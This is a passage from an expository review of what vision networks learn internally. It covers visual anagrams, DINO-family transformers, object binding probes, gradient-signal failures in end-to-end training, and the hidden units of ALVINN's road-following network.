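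*AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* (John, 2025), an account of the study from the Kempner Institute at Harvard, describes two conditions for this success. First, receptive fields had to grow gradually from layer to layer. Versions with small receptive fields throughout and a few global layers on top performed much worse, even though those top layers covered the entire image. Second, networks trained on contours that bent by about 20 degrees could detect a wide range of other curves, while those trained on different curvatures generalised less well.

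The experiment shows that a simple convolutional network can learn to join edges over long distances. AlexNet needed extra training to do this, so learning to classify ImageNet objects was evidently not enough.

### Visual anagrams

Doshi and colleagues came much closer to isolating global shape in their 2025 test of 86 networks. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. In one pair, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. The generator turns noise into a picture through a series of small corrections, and at each step the researchers combined the corrections for both arrangements. The set has 72 pairs covering nine kinds of animal.

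A network gets credit for a pair only if it identifies both pictures:

score = pairs with both pictures correct / all pairs

Random guessing would get both pictures right with probability (1/9)², or about 1.2%. A classifier that only counted features inside the pieces would give the same answer for both pictures, so it would always get at least one wrong. A classifier might also use accidental patterns where pieces meet, but BagNet's three versions solved between one and four of the 72 pairs, which suggests that these patterns don't help much.

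ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, well above chance but low for a network that classifies photographs so accurately. The highest scores, which approached human performance, came from vision transformers trained with captions or without labels. SigLIP, trained on images and text, scored 77.8%, while a transformer of similar size and ImageNet accuracy, trained only on labels, scored 23.6%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of captions, because the two networks also trained on different images.

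Training on repainted photographs greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. A network can increase its shape bias just by responding less to texture. Doshi and colleagues found that their ResNet-50 trained on repainted images still based its answers on small, highly textured fragments. This weakens the case that such training teaches global shape, although it shows that the network can work without its usual textures.

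They also compared each network's activations for different pairs of pictures. In ResNet-50, the activations were more similar for two pictures made of the same pieces than for two pictures of the same animal, all the way to the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, a transformer that scored 77.8%, sharing the same pieces had more effect on similarity in the early layers, and showing the same animal had more effect by the later ones.

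The researchers tested whether DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, uses relations between distant regions. They changed one layer at a time so that each patch could receive information only from patches one or two steps away. The anagram score, normally 61.1%, dropped sharply when they changed a middle layer this way, but barely changed when they blocked the nearby patches instead. DINOv2 therefore needs long-range information to solve the anagrams. The pictures are artificial and show only nine kinds of animal, so the result may not extend to all the objects these networks can recognise.

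### Recognition under blur, stylisation and changed backgrounds

Networks that depend on local features can fail when surfaces change, even when a person still sees the same object. When Geirhos and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on repainted photographs, the correct label was among its five best guesses only 16.4% of the time. After training on repainted photographs, it reached 79.0% on new ones and 82.6% on ordinary photographs. The network had already trained on ordinary photographs, which probably helped it reach 82.6%. Hermann and colleagues got smaller gains from colour distortion, noise, blur and larger crops. The share of images their network got right on its first guess rose from 22.4% to 30.5% for hand-drawn sketches and from 7.7% to 14.9% for repainted photographs.

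The network trained on repainted photographs also performed better than the standard network under noise, changes in contrast and nearly every other distortion Geirhos and colleagues tried, although it had not trained on any of them. It performed worse only under blur. The researchers suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges, which blur removes. Training on ordinary and repainted photographs together improved results on 13 of 15 kinds of corruption in a separate benchmark, including defocus and motion blur.

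Shape may not have caused these improvements. Burgert and colleagues cite research suggesting that repainted images can make a network more robust whether or not they increase its shape bias. More varied training images might instead help because the network can't depend on any one surface pattern.

A network may also recognise an object partly from what usually surrounds it. Baker and colleagues mention an experiment in which networks classified photographs better than chance even after researchers had removed the object. Across their 86 networks, Doshi and colleagues found that those with higher anagram scores relied more on the object and less on the background, with a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias. Resistance to noise had a correlation of 0.81 with the anagram score and 0.62 with shape bias. The anagram score is the better predictor of both, but these networks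 also differ in size, training data and training method, and any of those differences could improve both of the scores being correlated.

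## Parts, objects and depth in vision transformers trained without labels

Some of the networks that did best on the visual anagrams, such as DINOv2, learned without labels for what was in a photograph or where it was. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced the training method, called DINO, in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, and found that the resulting network partly separates objects from their background. Researchers have since found signs that DINO's successors represent depth, lighting and which patches belong to the same object. Most of this work reads information out of the network, and very little tests whether the network uses it.

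### Patches and attention

A vision transformer cuts the image into a grid of square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The network converts the pixels of each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and adds information about the patch's position. It also adds a class token, which belongs to no patch and gathers information from the whole image.

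Each layer then passes information between tokens through a process called attention. The layer computes three lists from each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight that token i gives to token j is

w_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j)

and token i receives the weighted sum of all the values, w_i1 v_1 + w_i2 v_2 + … If a token's query gives scores of 2, 1 and 0 with three keys, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so most of the information comes from the first token.

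A layer does this several times in parallel, with different learned weights each time. Each parallel version is called a head, and the small network that Caron and colleagues used has six heads in each of its 12 layers. Attention can connect opposite corners of the image from the first layer on, whereas a first-layer unit in a convolutional network covers only a few pixels.

### Learning from crops of the same image

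DINO trains two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. For each photograph, it takes two large crops that typically cover more than half the image and several small ones that cover less than half, and randomly changes their colours and sharpness. The student processes all the crops, and the teacher only the large ones. Each network outputs a probability P for each of a fixed number of categories, which have no assigned meaning. The loss for two different crops of the same photograph is

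H = −Σ P_teacher(i) × log P_student(i)

summed over the categories i. For a given teacher output, the loss is lowest when the student's output is the same.

Gradient descent changes only the student's weights, θ_s. The teacher's weights, θ_t, follow them slowly:

θ_t ← λθ_t + (1 − λ)θ_s

where λ rises from 0.996 to 1 during training. All the student's weights are therefore fitted at once, from pixels to a final target, but the target comes from the teacher instead of a person.

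The student could also match the teacher by giving the same output for every image. To prevent this, DINO subtracts a running average from the teacher's output, which keeps any one category from dominating. It also concentrates the output so that it does not spread evenly over all the categories. Caron and colleagues found that training fails if either step is missing.

Given a small crop of a dog's ear, the student network has to produce the same output as the teacher produces for a crop of most of the dog. Learning which parts belong to which animals would help, but because the loss doesn't refer to objects, recognising the grass would also help if it appears in both crops.

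Caron and colleagues tested the trained network by giving each ImageNet photograph the most common label among photographs with similar activations. The label was correct 72.8% of the time after a standard training run, and 67.9% when training left out the small crops. They used labels only for this test. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are later models in the same family, and DINOv2 was trained on a much larger collection of photographs.

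### Object outlines in attention maps

In the last layer, the class token gives a weight to every patch, so each attention head's weights form a map of the image. In DINO, these maps often follow the outline of the main object. Different heads pick out different objects or parts, including small ones such as a flag.

To measure this, Caron and colleagues kept the patches with the highest weights, up to 60% of the total weight, and compared the region they covered with outlines drawn by people. The table gives the overlap, calculated the same way as for the part detectors.

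| Small vision transformer | 16-pixel patches | 8-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 22.0% | 21.8% |
| Trained with labels | 27.3% | 23.7% |
| Trained with DINO | 45.9% | 44.7% |

The network trained with labels scored only slightly higher than an untrained one. DINO scored much higher, at 45.9%, but its outlines were still rough. The 60% cutoff also limits the score, because the cutoff is the same for objects of every size.

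*Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) analysed all the heads in these networks, found that only some pick out objects, and located objects more cleanly by combining only those heads.

Caron and colleagues also tested the patch features on video. They took an object's outline in the first frame and carried it forward by matching each patch to similar patches in earlier frames, without further training. The score averages region overlap and contour accuracy. With 8-pixel patches, the small network scored 69.9 after DINO training and 66.0 after training with labels. A larger DINO network scored 71.4, compared with 81.8 for a supervised video method.

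The gap between DINO and training with labels is therefore about 4 points on video and 21 points on the attention maps. The two scores measure different things, but they suggest that a network trained with labels also has much of the information needed to track an object. The two networks differ more in where the class token attends.

Training methods other than matching crops also produce these maps. *Teaching Matters* (2022) found similar overlap in networks trained with three other methods that use no labels, including MAE, which hides patches and learns to reconstruct them. In networks trained with labels or captions, the overlap was much lower in the late layers but closer to that of the label-free networks in the early and middle layers. *ViTAMINS* (2026) likewise reports that attention maps separate foreground from background in every label-free method it compared.

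Attention maps come closer than a probe's output to showing what the network uses, because attention weights are part of the network's own computation. But even a patch with a high weight contributes almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero.

### Whether patches of one object are bound together

To tell apart two dogs in a photograph, the network would have to separate the foreground from the background and also represent which patches belong to which dog, an ability that psychologists call binding. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether two patches belong to the same object.

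An ordinary linear probe is poorly suited to this. Suppose every patch of one dog has the value 1 and every patch of the other has −1. Two patches of the same dog add up to 2 or −2, and patches of different dogs add up to 0, so no single threshold on the sum separates the two cases. The product does, because it is 1 for the same dog and −1 for different dogs. Li and colleagues therefore used a probe that multiplies the activations of the two patches, x and y:

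p(same object) = sigmoid(xᵀWy + b)

where W is a learned table of weights and the sigmoid function converts the result into a probability. From the middle layers on, this probe did better than a linear one. It also did better than a probe that first assigned each patch to a class of object and then compared the classes.

Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so always answering "different" is correct 72.6% of the time. The probe reached 90.2% on DINOv2-Large, 84.2% on a transformer trained with labels, 82.9% on CLIP and 76.3% on MAE. The low score for MAE suggests that the result depends on training, not just on the transformer architecture. MAE's attention maps overlap with objects about as well as DINO's, so this overlap doesn't guarantee strong binding.

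Li and colleagues also made a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces. In the middle layers it increasingly separated individual objects, and in the later layers it grouped the cars as a class.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the probe's success depends heavily on distance. For two patches of the same object at a distance d, the average probability that the probe gave to "same object" roughly followed

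P(d) = a × e^(−d/λ) + c

In DINOv3, on a dataset of everyday scenes, the probability fell from 0.69 for the closest patches to 0.44 for patches more than 15 apart. The fitted length λ was about 5.5 patches, so the distance-dependent part shrinks to 37% of its size over each such interval. In another dataset, accuracy on pairs from the same object was 97.5% for objects of two to four patches, but 61.6% for objects of 64 patches or more.

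Singal attributes this decline to the network because three types of probe all showed it. But patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can learn during training that nearby patches tend to match, especially if their activations also encode position. All three probes could have learned this from the same kind of training pairs, so their agreement doesn't show that the decline comes from the network.

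The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes, even when the pairs were matched for distance or object size. A simple measure of similarity between activations showed a gap of only about 5 to 6 points, so similar appearance doesn't fully explain the probe's confusion. The probe grouped a part, such as a mug's handle, with the rest of the object as readily as it grouped two patches elsewhere on the object. Its output therefore depends partly on class and distance, and does not cleanly identify individual objects.

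Li and colleagues also changed the activations, which Singal did not do. They used the probe to isolate the part of each patch's activations that seemed to carry binding and, in layer 18 of DINOv2, shuffled that part between the patches of an image. They then retrained the small models that divide the image into regions and measured how much the predicted regions overlapped with the correct ones.

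| | Unchanged | Half shuffled | All shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap when labelling regions by class | 44.1% | 41.0% | 39.2% |
| Overlap when separating individual objects | 35.1% | 31.4% | 28.2% |
| DINO training loss | 0.618 | 0.659 | 0.675 |

The rise in the training loss is the most direct evidence that later layers use something in the shuffled activations, because the loss depends on the network's own output rather than on a model that researchers added later. It does not show that those layers use binding, since the probe may also have isolated other information, and shuffling almost any useful information between patches could raise the loss.

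Li and colleagues also tried the opposite change, moving each patch's binding activations towards the average for its true object. This raised the overlap for individual objects to 37.0% at full strength. The overlap for classes rose slightly at half strength, then fell to 43.6%. They acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between binding and task performance.

### Depth, surfaces and different viewpoints

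*Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024) tested whether networks represent the distance to each visible surface, the direction the surface faces, and which points in two photographs taken from different positions show the same point in the scene. Of the networks it compared, DINOv2 encoded distance and surface direction best, closely followed by the image generator Stable Diffusion. The networks generally had more trouble matching points across viewpoints. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) also found that DINOv2's matches drift away from the correct location as the viewpoint changes.

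*How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) compared DINOv2 with other models, including some trained on video. DINOv2 matched points across views very well, but probes recovered global three-dimensional properties poorly from its activations. The paper concludes that matching may be a biased measure of how much a network represents about three-dimensional space.

The two abilities can differ because a network can match points by appearance alone. If one chair leg has a scratch, a network could use a feature for scratched wood to match that leg across both photographs without representing where the leg is in the room. A network could also represent the distance to every surface in each photograph but have no feature that distinguishes one leg from another.

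Estimating depth also seems to depend on finer differences in the activations than labeling objects does. In their 2026 work on block-sparse featurizers, Fel and colleagues made DINOv3's activations coarser. Classification and segmentation were almost unaffected as long as the activations kept about 80% of their variance, but depth estimation needed about 90% to keep 95% of its accuracy.

### Borders, depth cues and "elsewhere" features in DINOv2

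A depth probe can succeed without showing which visual cues its estimates come from. To look for these cues, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. It described DINOv2's activations using 32,000 features, or concepts, with eight active for each token, and accounted for over 88% of the variance in those activations.

They then trained linear models on DINOv2's activations to classify images, divide them into regions and estimate depth. Because both the autoencoder and these models are linear at this step, they could calculate how much each concept contributes to an output:

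importance = average activation of the concept × its weight in the output

A concept with an average activation of 0.2 and a weight of 3 adds 0.6 to the output on average. This contribution measures what the added model uses, but it is not evidence that DINOv2 itself uses the concept. Li and colleagues' retrained segmentation models have the same limitation.

The 50 concepts most important for dividing images into regions all responded along the edges of objects, such as limbs and the sides of towers. To study the concepts used for depth, the researchers removed one kind of clue from the images at a time, for example by blurring away shadows, and recorded how the concepts responded. The three main groups responded to perspective, such as lines that converge in the distance; to shadows and gradual changes in light; and to sudden changes in the level of detail. The last group resembles the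 high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1. Some concepts combined several clues.

The concepts most important for classification usually included one that was active almost everywhere except on the object. One such concept, for rabbits, was active in the patches around the rabbit, but this activity disappeared when the researchers masked the rabbit. The signal therefore depends on the rabbit, even though a map of where the concept is active would make the classifier appear to rely on the background.

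Fel, Wang and colleagues interpret these concepts as a form of logic, in which the object is in the image but not here. A simpler possible explanation is that attention, which can copy information between patches, copies it from the rabbit's patches to the others. A background patch may then carry a signal that a rabbit is present without representing "not here" separately. The masking experiment shows that the signal depends on the rabbit, which fits both explanations.

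This version of DINOv2 has a class token and four register tokens, which correspond to no patch and carry some information about the image as a whole. Hundreds of concepts were active only in registers, and those the researchers examined responded to properties such as lighting, motion blur and lens distortion. A single concept was active only in the class token, and it was active for every image.

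### Concept dimensions and lighting in DINOv3

Light varies in strength and direction, so a feature for lighting needs to represent more than whether light is present. The block-sparse method gives each concept several dimensions to represent such variation. Fel and colleagues applied this method to the last layer of DINOv3 and measured how many dimensions the concepts used.

Their main measure, stable rank, is 3 if a concept varies equally in three directions and not at all in any others. It is close to 1 if one direction accounts for nearly all the variation. Even when the researchers allowed each concept 16 dimensions, the average stable rank levelled off at about 3, so they conclude that concepts in DINOv3 typically span two to four dimensions. One concept, for example, ranged gradually from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets.

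The number depends on the measure, however. Stable rank gives little weight to directions with small variation. The researchers also calculated effective rank, which gives those directions more weight. It was roughly 60% to 66% of the 16 available dimensions, or about ten, for two of their three methods, but only about 17%, or fewer than three, for the third. The two to four dimensions are therefore better understood as the main directions in which a typical concept varies than as a complete count.

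To look for blocks that respond to lighting, the researchers rendered twelve 3D models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, with the sun at different directions and heights. They knew the exact lighting in every image, so they could rank the blocks by how closely each one followed it across all the objects. Of the two blocks that stood out, one varied in strength with the amount of sunlight reaching the object, at every height of the sun, and the other varied with the amount of cast shadow. Both were active for all twelve objects, so neither is specific to one shape.

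The researchers picked these two blocks from thousands because they followed the lighting in these scenes, so selection may explain some of the close match, although a block is unlikely to follow the sun across twelve objects by chance. A more serious alternative is that the first block responds to brightness in general, which depends on a surface's color as well as the sunlight on it. Renderings of light and dark objects under the same sun would help show whether the block responds to sunlight or to overall brightness.

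Even if the block does represent sunlight, the experiment shows only that someone can read that information out. Fel and colleagues tested the effect of changing blocks in SDXL, not in DINOv3. The lighting blocks come from DINOv3's last layer, so no later layer could use them. To test whether they are used, researchers would have to change them and measure the effect on a system built on DINOv3, such as a depth estimator.

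## A task on which the intermediate features did not form

The image classifiers described so far learned detectors for edges, curves and object parts without being given targets for them. But training doesn't always produce the features a task needs, even when those features would make the task easy. *Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2016; first submitted in 2013) describes a simple visual task on which ordinary networks did no better than guessing.

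### Three block figures

Each image is 64 by 64 pixels, in pure black and white, and contains three figures made of small squares, like Tetris pieces. Each figure has one of ten shapes. A program rotates each figure by a multiple of 90 degrees, draws it at one of two sizes and places it in one of 64 square cells, so that no two figures overlap. The network has to determine whether all three have the same shape.

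One way to solve this is to identify the shape in each cell and then compare the shapes. Gülçehre and Bengio built a two-part network that could perform both steps. The lower part processes each cell separately and outputs 11 numbers, enough for one per shape and one for an empty cell. The upper part takes the numbers from all 64 cells and gives the answer.

They trained this network end to end, using only the final answers. They also trained it with hints, where the lower part first learned to name the shape in each cell and the upper part then learned from its outputs. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers on new images. Guessing gets about 50% wrong.

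| Network | 20,000 training images | 40,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fully connected network | 49.3 | 49.9 | 50.1 |
| Convolutional network | 49.8 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| Two-part network, final answers only | 48.6 | 36.0 | 12.4 |
| Two-part network, with hints | 30.7 | 3.1 | 0.01 |

Each step is easy to learn separately. The lower part learned to identify the shapes perfectly in one pass through 40,000 images. In another experiment, a simple network that received the correct shape for every cell quickly learned to compare the shapes without error. The two-part network could therefore represent a solution, but training on the final answers did not produce one.

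Trained on 20,000 images, the two-part network without hints got every training image right but almost half of the new ones wrong, so it had memorised the images instead of learning to compare shapes. These error rates don't show what its lower part computed. The shapes may still have been decodable there, since many features can be decoded even from an untrained network, but the network did not use them in a way that worked on new images.

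Training without hints worked better under some conditions. A larger version of the two-part network, after an extensive search for good settings, got only 6.7% of new images wrong. Rescaling the lower part's outputs to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 also helped. In a test with a continuous stream of new images, the error fell to 27.5% after about a million images with this rescaling, but was still 50.1% after about 1.6 million without it.

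Brief training with shape labels was also enough. After one pass, the network still got 39% of new images wrong, but further training on the final answers alone reduced this to 0% within 18 passes. Training on the figures without labels did not help. One model trained this way could generate valid figures, but a network whose first layer started from that model's weights still did no better than chance on new images.

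Ramapuram and Webb later solved the task without hints in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning* (2018). They used a small fully connected network with newer general-purpose methods for setting the starting weights, rescaling activations and choosing the size of each training step. It reached 100% accuracy with 486,000 training images and about 99% with 80,000. Their copy of the original network also made progress, but only after more than 1,000 passes through the data. The final answers therefore contained a usable but weak signal.

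Ramapuram and Webb then made the task harder. Each image contained eight symbols of up to four types, and the network had to determine whether every symbol could be paired with another of its type. After 100 million images, ResNet-34 averaged 79% and VGG16 was still at about 51%. A network that adds up the evidence for each type of symbol over the whole image reached 100%, without labels for the symbols. A suitable architecture can therefore replace intermediate targets, but Ramapuram and Webb designed this one using what they knew about the problem.

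### Why the useful part of the gradient shrinks

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, studied a similar failure in a task whose difficulty they could adjust. Each input consists of k separate images, and each image contains one straight line. Let y be 1 if a line slopes upwards and −1 if it slopes downwards. The label for the whole input is

h = y₁ × y₂ × … × y_k

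so it is 1 if the number of downward lines is even. A convolutional network gives each image a score, and a second network combines the scores.

When trained with only h as the target, both networks learned the task for one or two images but made no progress for three or more, even after 20,000 training steps. When the researchers also provided the slope of each line as a target, the networks learned the task in only 2,500 steps for every k tested.

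To see why, suppose there are three images and the label is 1. The first line slopes upwards if the other two slope the same way, and downwards if they don't. Until the network can recognise the slopes of the other two lines, the label doesn't help it learn to recognise the first line's slope.

The gradient shows the same problem. Let p be the network's output and g = ∂p/∂w the change in that output as the weights change. For the loss ½(p − h)², averaged over all inputs (written E), the gradient is

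E[(p − h)g] = E[p g] − E[h g]

The label appears only in the last term, so all the information about the task is in E[h g].

A simplified network makes it possible to calculate how this term shrinks. Suppose its output is the product of its scores for the k images, p = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_k, and that each score is about 1 in size. The first image's contribution to g is (∂s₁/∂w) × s₂ × … × s_k. The images are independent, so when this is multiplied by h and averaged, the result splits into one factor per image:

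E[y₁ ∂s₁/∂w] × E[y₂s₂] × … × E[y_k s_k] = E[y₁ ∂s₁/∂w] × ρ^(k−1)

Here ρ = E[ys] measures how well the scores match the slopes. It is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The first factor is the signal the network would get from training directly on the slope of the first line, and the second factor weakens that signal. If ρ is 0.1 early in training, 10% of the signal remains with two images, 1% with three and 0.1% with four. Training directly on the slopes avoids the second factor, so extra images do not weaken the signal.

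A weak signal would matter less if training could measure it exactly, but training estimates it from a limited number of examples. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore compare the signal with the random variation between examples:

Sig = ‖E[h g]‖²

Noi = E‖h g − E[h g]‖²

Since h² is always 1, Noi equals E‖g‖² − Sig, so the noise does not shrink with the signal. Averaging over n examples divides the noise by n, so n must be at least about Noi/Sig for the signal to stand out. In the simplified network with ρ = 0.1, each extra image divides Sig by 100, so training needs roughly 100 times as many examples. The researchers found that in their actual network, before training, Sig/Noi was extremely small with three or more images. When the ratio is that small, even rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic can help hide the signal.

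They also proved a more general result that applies to any differentiable network. It replaces each image with d random numbers and the slope with an unknown linear rule, and measures how much the gradient depends on which rule is correct. If the answers of two rules have a correlation of c on one image, their products over k images have a correlation of c^k. With c = 0.1 and k = 3, that is 0.001, so the possible targets are almost unrelated to one another. A fixed g cannot correlate strongly with many unrelated targets, just as an arrow cannot point in many perpendicular directions at once. The variance of the gradient across the rules is therefore at most

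G² × O(√(k log d / d))^k

where G² is an upper limit on the average squared size of g, and O stands for an unspecified constant factor. For images of 784 pixels, and leaving out that constant, the part after G² is about 0.09 for one image, 0.017 for two and 0.004 for three. The gradient is then almost the same whichever rule is correct. This is an average over all possible rules, so a network whose design or starting weights happen to suit the actual rule may do better.

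Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues contrast their explanation with that of Gülçehre and Bengio, who attributed the failure on block figures to "effective local minima". The two accounts differ less than the term suggests, because Gülçehre and Bengio use it for any point where training stalls, whatever the cause. The gradient argument also plausibly explains why one pass of hints helped so much. That pass made the network's shape scores better than chance, which would strengthen the signal from the final answers. However, the block task isn't a product of slopes, so the formula applies to it only by analogy.

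Depth can cause a similar breakdown even when the final target is simple. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017) describes an experiment that stacked extra modules on top of a network for recognising handwritten digits. With one extra module, the network reached nearly 99% accuracy. It learned to classify all the digits in only 3 of 10 runs with two extra modules, 1 of 10 with three, and none with four.

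The gradient argument also suggests why ImageNet classifiers don't need intermediate targets to learn many of their features. A fur detector lowers the loss even if the network has learned little else, because fur makes some labels more likely. In the block task, the shape of one figure gives no information about whether the other two match it, so a shape detector is useless until the network can compare shapes. Gradient descent forms a feature when a small step towards it already improves the output, so it can fail to form a feature that would solve the task only once finished.

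### How many examples each approach needs

Even if gradient descent can find a solution, someone has to check that it is reliable. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) compared how much data this check requires for end-to-end systems and for systems made of separate parts. They worked at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, and were interested in self-driving cars, where failures must be extremely rare.

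A tester can't tell whether a system fails with probability ε or 2ε from far fewer than 1/(2ε) examples, because even at the higher rate, only one failure occurs in that many examples on average. If ε is one in a million, 1/(2ε) is 500,000 examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect training to need several orders of magnitude more.

Separate parts can reduce this number. Suppose an accident happens only if T things go wrong at once, with probabilities P₁ to P_T. Then

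P(accident) ≤ c^T × P₁ × P₂ × … × P_T

where c limits how much more likely each failure becomes once the others have happened. With three failures that each have a probability of one in a million, and c = 1.1, the limit is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By their formula, about 16 million examples without any of the three failures would establish this with 95% confidence. Testing only for accidents would take more than 10¹⁷ examples.

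The saving depends almost entirely on c. If a single cause, such as heavy snow, made all three failures happen together, the true rate could be as high as one in a million, nearly a trillion times the estimate. Measuring c directly would require data on combinations of failures that are too rare to observe. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that the assumption is reasonable for a car directly ahead, because it is easier to detect than a typical car elsewhere in the image. They also acknowledge that end-to-end training has the advantage of not needing labels for each part.

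Intermediate targets have a smaller advantage in recent theory on models that produce an answer in several steps, as language models do. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that the number of examples needed does not depend on the number of steps if the training data include the intermediate steps. If the data include only final answers, the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) describes problems where it does grow that fast, and notes that learning from final answers can be computationally hard even when learning each step is easy. But intermediate targets don't always make learning easier. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case where every possible rule leads to the same final answer, so predicting that answer requires no examples,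 while learning the rule for each step can require many.

### Same-different judgements in pretrained vision transformers

A network can also start with useful features from earlier training on a different task. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers to compare objects. In their first task, each image contains two objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and the network has to determine whether they match in both. In the second, each image contains two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "same" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither.

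The versions that started from CLIP and DINOv2 answered correctly on at least 97% of new images in both tasks. For the first task, they trained on only 6,400 images, with no labels for the shape or colour of individual objects.

CLIP compares objects in two stages. Through the first six layers, the patches of each object attend strongly to other patches of the same object. Attention to the other object in the pair rises during these layers and peaks in layer 5 or 6, depending on the task. In the second task, attention between the two pairs peaks after that. Neither the architecture alone nor pretraining guarantees these stages. A transformer trained on the first task from random weights had almost no attention heads that attended only within objects, and the original DINO, which was pretrained, did not show this sequence on the second task.

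To test whether the network uses shape and colour, Lepori and colleagues searched for a part of the activations that carried each property and replaced it with the same part from another image. If two objects differ only in colour, giving them matching colour activations should change the answer from "different" to "same". In CLIP's early layers, they could change colour without disturbing shape, and vice versa. This is much stronger evidence that the network uses these properties than the attention patterns are. But the search is trained to make the replacements succeed, and critics have shown that, if misused, it can misrepresent how a network works. Lepori and colleagues followed published advice for avoiding this.

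They also tested how general the comparison is by giving both objects the same artificial activations. A network that could compare any activations would always answer "same". In the early layers, it usually did so for sums of familiar activations, and less reliably for blends of them. It did not do so for random activations. The comparison therefore extends somewhat beyond the colours and shapes seen in training, but only to activations that resemble familiar ones.

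Pretraining probably helps because its own objective rewards learning about shape and colour. These properties often appear in captions, and they help to match different crops of the same photograph. In the slope formula, ρ would then start well above 0, and the final answers would provide a much stronger signal for learning the comparison. Lepori and colleagues did not measure gradients, so this explanation is untested. They did find that a deficiency in either stage can prevent a network from learning to compare objects. They also found that repairing either stage is enough for simple comparisons, while more complex ones need both repaired.

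## Steering a car from camera pixels with ALVINN and PilotNet

Steering is much better suited to end-to-end training than comparing block figures, because a network that can find only the right-hand edge of the road will still steer better than one that guesses. ALVINN (1989) and PilotNet (2016) both learned to follow roads without any training targets for lanes or road edges. ALVINN was small enough for its developer to work out what individual units did. For PilotNet, researchers mostly identified which parts of the image affected its steering.

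### ALVINN's road and edge detectors

ALVINN, short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau (1989) gave the network a video image of only 30 by 32 pixels, taken from the blue part of the colour signal, where the road stood out best. The network also received an 8 by 32 laser rangefinder image, which showed how close obstacles were, and one number for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These 1,217 inputs fed 29 hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. The hidden units fed 45 output units for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and one more for the road's relative brightness.

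Each hidden unit in ALVINN had its own weight for every pixel, unlike in a convolutional network, so the unit's weights form a picture as large as the input image.

Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated images of roads. The correct steering direction for each image was the one that would bring the van to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead. The target output was 1.00 for that direction and fell to 0.89, 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10 for successive directions on either side. After 40 passes through the images, the network's strongest output was within two units of the correct one for about 90% of new simulated images. The network also drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second.

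The hidden units learned different features depending on the roads in the training images. When all the roads had the same width, most units responded to a whole road in one to three positions. For example, one unit responded to a light-coloured road slightly left or right of centre, and its output weights favoured a slight left or right turn.

When the roads varied in width, units detected single edges instead. An edge gives less information about direction if the width is unknown. If the left edge is at pixel 5, the centre is at pixel 10 for a road 10 pixels wide, but at pixel 15 for a road 20 pixels wide. The left-edge unit Pomerleau examined therefore supported a wide range of directions, and the network needed right-edge units to choose among them.

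The weights from the rangefinder to the hidden units also made sense. Obstacles in the road position that a unit detected lowered its activation, and obstacles beside that position raised it. But when Pomerleau replaced the rangefinder image with one that showed no obstacles, the network drove no noticeably worse, so it did not need obstacle information to follow a road.

### Measuring what each hidden unit contributes

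Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), described later versions of ALVINN that learned in under five minutes from a person's driving and could drive at up to 55 miles per hour. Networks trained on highways learned to detect lane markings. Pomerleau found that pictures of the weights only roughly explained each unit. For example, one unit that seemed to detect a road on the left weighted the road's borders most heavily and had some negative weights for the middle of the road. A left-edge detector also had large weights from the far right of the image, which he could not explain.

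To measure a unit's role, he varied the position and angle of the road in the input image. For each combination, he calculated

contribution = hidden unit's activation × its weight to the correct output unit

Activations in this network range from −1 to 1, so a unit with a negative activation can still support the correct output if its weight to that output is also negative. For example, an activation of −0.8 and a weight of −0.5 contribute +0.4. One unit that mainly supported left turns also helped the van drive straight ahead in this way.

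In a network with four hidden units, Pomerleau calculated each unit's contribution to the correct output and to an incorrect output 15 places away. Only units 1 and 3 raised the activation of the correct output. Units 2 and 4 helped by suppressing the incorrect output, although they also lowered the correct one for almost every road. Unit 2 was active for many different roads, so its activations alone would not have revealed this role. Pomerleau and his thesis adviser, David Touretzky, also published the method in 1993, in *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis*.

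The same calculation showed that a network Pomerleau had trained on a stretch of road without left turns would fail. The problem was hard to see in its weights, but when he varied the road's position and angle, the network strongly suppressed the correct output for roads that needed a left turn.

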